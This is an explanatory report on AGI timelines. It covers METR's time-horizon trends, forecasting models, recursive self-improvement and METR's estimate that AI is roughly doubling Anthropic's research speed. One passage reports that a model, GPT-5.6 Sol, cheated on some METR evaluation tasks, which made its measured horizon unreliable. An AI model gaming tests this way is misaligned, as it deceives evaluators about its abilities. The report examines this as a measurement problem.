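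log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

From August 2026, that leads to May 2028. Nobody knows the current uplift precisely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, as roughly the lowest plausible value. An internal survey at Anthropic gave 4. With an uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives spring 2029, and with 4 it gives autumn 2027. That spread is much narrower than two decades, but the calculation assumes a fixed doubling time of five months.

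The authors added a third method based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year, and guessed what a company's revenue would be when it first had an automated coder.

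All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same three authors set the parameters for every method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen them. The three acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

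Two of the model's authors also did not fully trust its output. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. An earlier model had given December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks his estimate was closer. Lifland and colleagues reported that by November, new evidence about AI's effect on research had led all three to forecast much earlier dates.

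### Do timed software tasks resemble real work?

People widely share METR's chart of time horizons on social media, often suggesting that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to this use of the chart, and METR also rejects the inference. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined goals. The human times are how long a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project would take, and an experienced employee would often need less time. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

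Newer models haven't closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the capabilities index. All six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The growth rate may still be similar in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data for many of them. METR found similar exponential trends there, although the horizons were very different. If the growth rate is the same, a shorter horizon delays a forecast only modestly. For example, if the horizon for real programming jobs were a tenth as long as on METR's tasks but doubled just as quickly, it would reach any given length 3.3 doublings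 later, or about 13 months at four months per doubling.

The delay could be much longer if the harder parts of the job improve more slowly. They plausibly might, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it does more for coding than for choosing a research direction. METR included work that is harder to check in a new version of its tests, released on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

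Halstead had considered a similar possibility in August. He thought that AI's weak reasoning about what is true and its failure to do what users intend might be what holds back an automated coder. These faults already reduce how much AI helps programmers, so today's uplift figures should reflect them. But if AI overcomes them more slowly than it gains technical skill, he expects the uplift trend to slow.

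### Can the tests still measure the newest models?

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When it published the result for Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The following month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.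 METR (2026) also ran another June model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

Errors in the human task times have a smaller effect. METR treats the average time for each task as exact and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for both and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling that would move a forecast by about five months.

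Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be an artefact of the scale. This can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, when the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

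*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results. The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set. The exponential growth has continued on work that a computer can check.

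## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. If the pace stays doubled, AGI should arrive sooner than the older trends suggest, and it could arrive much sooner if the pace keeps rising. A continued rise would depend on **recursive self-improvement**, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI.

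### Good's argument and the modern version

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

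Good's conclusion needs another premise, because each machine may find its successor harder to design. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, the successor takes two years to design the next one, and each later design takes longer still. The machines would keep improving, but there would be no explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, later recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates: how much more intelligence does a machine gain by using the intelligence it has to improve itself?

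Good's loop could begin earlier than he described, before a machine is better than everyone at everything. An AI that is worse than the best researchers can still write their code and run their experiments.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Once AI does nearly all the research, and if computing power stays fixed, progress keeps accelerating when

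a × b > d

Here, an AI's software doubles in quality each time it needs half the computing power for the same ability.

- **a** is the gain in labour. When the software becomes twice as good, the AI does 2ᵃ times as much research work.
- **b** is how much that labour helps without extra computing power for experiments. Doubling the labour makes research 2ᵇ times as fast, so a *b* of 1 means twice as fast and a *b* of 0 means no faster.
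- **d** is the growing difficulty. After each doubling in the quality of the software, the next one takes 2ᵈ times as much research.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so *b* is 0.55. If *a* is 2 and *d* is 1, then *a* × *b* is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If *d* is 1.3 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer. These values of *a* and *d* are only examples, but they show that a modest change in *d*, which is uncertain, can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

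AI can make research much faster even if the condition fails. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast without any explosion. So even a large speedup from AI doesn't by itself show that the loop will take off.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast research is going comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the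 data.

Anthropic also showed METR the scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Ben Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that growth had sped up by a factor of about two, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

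Including the scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These scores also make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this if only the public models were included.

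Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the doubling would be measurement error.

All these figures come from well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. METR is unsure how closely the scores track ability in real-world work, and Anthropic's newest models are approaching the maximum score on many of its tests.

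Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may well be true, but publishing everything might not settle the argument, because METR found that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

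### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

From the doubling and the 80%, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure is easy to check. Separate speed-ups multiply, so AI's factor and the factor for everything else must multiply to 2. Giving AI 80% of the doubling on this scale means

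2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 for AI and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else

The alternative is to take 80% of the *extra* speed, which gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Starting from the measured 1.9 instead of a round 2 gives 1.67 by the first method and 1.72 by the second. The choice of method therefore matters little, but the two inputs matter a good deal:

| Overall acceleration | AI's factor if its share is 50% | AI's factor if its share is 80% |
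|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would require a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what a doubling of overall progress would require. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) AI improves through larger training runs and better software. To double overall progress through software alone, software would have to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

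Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be letting each researcher do about ten days' work in a day.

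Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her result. This supports her result only weakly, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey was little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons were that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

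Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but the amount of code is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that the increase would still mean more than twice as much effective work per researcher if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

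Greenblatt's earlier estimate, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was much lower. He estimated that AI made researchers' work about 1.55 times as fast, and he thought well-informed employees believed the factor was closer to 1.5 than 4. He estimated that a true factor of 4 would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, which is almost exactly the speed-up the AI Futures Project now attributes to AI. Either AI's help grew enormously in a few months, or Greenblatt's estimate was too low, or the AI Futures Project's is too high.

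Tadepalli argues that METR's current estimate of AI's share, 80%, is too high. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the computing power used for experiments is a separate input. If researchers' labour and their computing power both grew fourfold beyond the earlier trend, research would go four times as fast in the model with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Labour would account for only 55% of that speedup. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its true share is below half.

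AI arguably still deserves credit for the extra computing power, since Anthropic would not have found it worthwhile otherwise. But the feedback loop is weaker if it works this way, because an AI can supply more labour almost as soon as it exists, whereas extra computing power has to come from new chips or be diverted from other uses of Anthropic's existing chips.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met if the company both observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in other inputs such as computing power.

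In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

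METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since either observing or expecting the acceleration is enough. But the statement doesn't confirm METR's estimate that progress has already doubled.

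### Will AI take over the research in 2027?

In a revised forecast published the same day, Lifland and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028, again assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress much. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

The group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

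| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the loop | Some time in 2027, if the loop takes off |
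| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that reach a factor of 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so they could give dates that are too late. The estimate based on staff reports could also be too early, because the staff may exaggerate. All the methods rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent of one another. If Anthropic's test scores overstate the acceleration, several of the dates are too early.

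The February date needs particular caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, so keeping only the simulations that reached 1.7 leaves a few unusual ones. Also requiring that the factor was only 1.2 in May gives a later date, because it rules out many of the simulations in which AI improves fastest. The group suspects that something is wrong with the model or its settings but is not sure what.

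Others had also expected much less acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 and superforecasters gave 8%. METR now considers a factor of 3 plausible at Anthropic, which makes 8% look low. But this test-score estimate for one company can't show whether the forecasters were wrong, because the pilot measured progress in effective compute.

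Research judgement is one reason to expect a later date than 2027. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". In the typical simulation behind the February date, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This could be consistent with METR's finding, because a median researcher may not make such contributions alone either. But a superhuman AI researcher would need to make them, and AI designed no useful evaluations in METR's newer tests, which suggests that judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

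Computing power may also limit the loop. The strongest version of this view is that speeding up labour achieves little unless the supply of computing power also grows faster. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules this version out, because he believes only labour has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew faster too, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which AI labour alone can't provide. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis.

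If AI did not cause the acceleration by supplying much more labour, then Anthropic got more progress from its research than people had expected, for instance because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. In the formula, that is a lower *d* instead of a higher *a*, and either change makes an explosion more likely. Davidson concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

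The evidence comes from one company, but this is less of a problem than it might seem. The AI Futures Project's milestone is reached when any one company builds a superhuman AI researcher, so slower progress elsewhere would not delay it. However, METR's figure may be wrong even for Anthropic, and the estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He found METR's result less surprising than most people did, partly because Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

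## Why do individual experts disagree about the date?

Some experts think AI could surpass people at nearly everything during 2027, while others expect its largest effects to take decades. They often have different milestones in mind, but they also disagree about whether AI will soon automate AI research, and whether that automation would quickly give AI the abilities it still lacks.

### Who expects what

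Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecasts "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In 2024, he described it as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he judged it likely if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two, which would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and called for a slower pace.

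Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August that the company might have an AGI-level system for internal use by the end of 2026, according to ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. A plan he published in June with his chief scientist sounds more modest. It suggested that AI might be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). Either Altman became more optimistic over the summer, or by "AGI" he means something less than a replacement for his researchers. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a term that has no agreed threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

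Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human ratings, recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In 2023 he had given a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, by 2030. The milestones differ, but both are extreme, and his dates have moved much closer.

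The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects it by 2030 and finds 2027 plausible (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade in January 2026. He means a system with every human cognitive ability, including the originality to invent something like general relativity.

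Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models will not reach human-level AI however large they get. He left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. François Chollet cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from ten years to five in August 2025, though people often group him with LeCun and Marcus because he designs puzzles meant to expose what AI can't do.

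According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In April 2025, his median was 2045 for automating remote work alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't forecast AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades and doubt that any single level of ability would mark the turning point.

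| Person | Statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | August 2026 | AGI-level system inside OpenAI | Possible by the end of 2026 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Likely after one or two more years of scaling |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
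| Hassabis | January 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Chollet | August 2025 | AI that learns new skills as efficiently as people | About five years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Marcus | December 2025 | Flexibility and reliability like a person's | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| LeCun | 2025 | Human-level AI | Not by scaling language models; no firm year |
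| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Economic transformation | Decades |

Chollet is a well-known critic of language models, but his five-year estimate gives a date of 2030, close to those of Hassabis and Patel. Half of the experts' statements also predate the mathematical results of 2026.

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project seem much further apart than they are. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. When Patel brought them together for a debate, they agreed that this was not a huge difference. But it can have a large effect on a median. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research takes off and brings full automation before 2029, and that otherwise the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the following 30 years. The slower route then has to supply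 another 30 percentage points:

0.2 + 0.8 × (years after the start of 2029 ÷ 30) = 0.5

The answer is 11.25 years, or early 2040. If the chance of a takeoff is 45%, the median moves to late 2031, and if it is above 50%, the median falls before 2029. Erdil didn't derive his date this way, but the example shows how two people's dates can differ by a decade mainly because they disagree about how likely one event is.

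### Can scaling present methods reach AGI?

Amodei's forecast relies on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Amodei, found that a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as training uses more computing power, *C*:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

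According to the formula, ten times the computing power cuts the error in predicting text by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29%. The formula covers only text prediction, though Amodei sees more than a decade of evidence that general abilities also improve with computing power. Greater abilities have usually come with smaller errors, but nobody can calculate what error would correspond to a country of geniuses.

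LeCun objects that text is the wrong training material. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight as a large language model does from its training text, and the child understands objects and causes far better. Marcus expects neural networks to keep failing unpredictably on cases unlike their training data unless developers combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Chollet argues that more training improves skill at familiar kinds of task, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn unfamiliar ones quickly.

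The results of 2026 have made it hard to defend the broadest version of these objections, that present methods can produce only variations on known answers. Patel recounts that an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. That doesn't settle the dispute about scaling, because developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them up. Marcus has argued since 2025 that models which run code are already partly the hybrids he asked for. A proof also doesn't address LeCun's main complaint, that models don't understand physical objects.

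In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, though sceptics often cite the result as evidence for late dates. It also didn't ask whether current approaches would be enough with one or two new ideas, which is roughly what Hassabis expects may be necessary. A respondent could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2028. The respondents were mostly academics, and they answered before AI had solved any famous open problem.

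Interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 suggest that the answer depends partly on where a researcher works (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The group included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They were asked about AI that can contribute meaningfully to developing leading models, a much lower bar than AGI. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvement. The academics had more varied views, and several saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. One professor, though, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he described as a "humongous search" through possible settings.

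If AI can do such a search, it might find the missing ideas itself. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central technique, attention, was already in use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. Patel infers that much of AI research consists of combining known ideas and testing them persistently, which present systems do well. This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because researchers in 2015 had many other combinations to try and no way of knowing which would matter. An AI that can run thousands of experiments needs less foresight, but it needs enough computing power to run them.

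### Can models learn on the job?

A new employee who is only moderately useful in the first week may be hard to replace after six months of learning on the job. Today's models mostly lack this ability, which researchers call continual learning. Developers fix a model's weights at the end of training, so it can use notes and whatever fits in its working memory, but it doesn't build lasting skill from experience.

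Patel spent much of 2025 arguing that this gap would delay AGI, and he still thinks it limits what AI can do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem still can't be his video editor. One of his critics, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely accepts this observation, but argues that AI needs to be good at only one occupation, AI research, to start fixing its weaknesses in the others.

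Companies can also get round the problem by giving the model experience before it starts work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (Invertedpassion, 2026) describes how specialist firms divide the economy into ever smaller kinds of work and pay an expert in each to build a simulated office. A simulation of a cross-border private-equity deal might contain confidential documents, a spreadsheet and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these simulations and train their models in them. The business is already worth about $10 billion.

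This should work well for tasks that thousands of people do in much the same way. It helps less with what only one company's staff know, such as which client needs careful handling. The amount developers spend on simulations suggests that their models don't easily learn such things from ordinary experience. Invertedpassion expects even the most advanced AI to have uneven abilities, partly for this reason.

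How much the gap delays AGI depends on the definition. If an AI had to learn each job as a person does, it would not meet a strict reading of high-level machine intelligence until it could learn that way. Ryan Greenblatt now interprets top-expert-dominating AI as not requiring narrow experience of a particular workplace, so the gap matters less under that definition. Christiano goes further and argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. Kokotajlo expects AI to overcome its current inefficiency at learning fairly soon after it takes over AI research. Neither argument works if continual learning turns out to need years of trials in real workplaces, because faster research inside a company can't shorten those years much.

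### Do skills in checkable tasks carry over to messy ones?

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities. He adds that these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company will readily use a training method that works even if nobody understands why.

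In Patel's route, AI first becomes good at AI research, where many results are checkable, and then uses that research to find better general learning methods. He is not claiming that a model good at mathematics will also be good at, say, managing people. He points to two precedents for this route. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it later proved just as useful for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods then spread to many other subjects.

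Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's essay, objected that most of the work lies in choosing what to measure, because a company can raise almost any score, but it is much harder to devise one that captures good judgement and that a model can't game. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as a model's error on text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

He also commissioned a test of where progress has come from. He and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 worth of computing. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which an AI researcher can do without being an expert in law or medicine.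 This partly answers Wu, but progress in pre-training is easy to measure, and the study can't show that developers will find equally good measures for taste, honesty or long-term judgement.

The people Field and colleagues interviewed had the same worry. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected deciding to be harder for AI. A PhD student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI would come up with ideas easily but have difficulty picking out the good ones.

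The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to figures that Patel cites, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use internal coding agents most heavily increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. These companies clearly find AI useful for research, but spending and the share of work that AI "leads" are poor measures of its judgement. In METR's November tests, however, AI designed no useful evaluations, and designing evaluations is close to the skill that Wu considers decisive.

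Erdil thinks that even if AI became good at the research, the evidence is too weak to give a high probability to an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. He describes such an explosion as ten years of progress in six months. That is 20 times the normal rate, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic is a factor of about two. Chollet has also argued that diminishing returns would prevent an explosion, which is compatible with his fairly early date for AGI.

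### Does capability or adoption set the date?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a reliable product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. One of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals, courts and power stations have good reasons to adopt AI systems slowly.

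This argument is much stronger about when AI will transform the economy than about when AGI will exist, because an AI company can use a model for its own research without first persuading a hospital to adopt it. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. One said that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling that computing power to customers would be a waste. Others thought companies would have to sell their models anyway, because they need revenue to raise money.

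That need for money means adoption can affect capability, because developers can afford fewer chips if customers are slow to pay. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. One possible reason is that customers need time to find uses for better models, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Another is that the progress has been mostly in checkable work, which is only a small part of what businesses would pay for. Patel puts information technology at 1% of the economy, and well-specified coding at a small fraction of that.

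Companies or governments could also delay AGI deliberately. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and its timing does too. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If the company produced a new model every 60 days and all progress stopped during the wait, each round would take 74 days, or 23% longer. The real delay would be smaller, since older models can keep working. Amodei says the waiting period could grow. Altman also wants limits on recursive self-improvement, so both men's early dates describe when AGI could arrive, which may be sooner than they hope it will.

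### What each side has to gain

Company heads need investors to believe that powerful AI is near. 新智元 points out that OpenAI published its June plan on the same day it confidentially filed for a share listing. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, which gives it a reason to welcome evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Some statements by company heads are closer to advertising than forecasting. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that Altman promised on 2 December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

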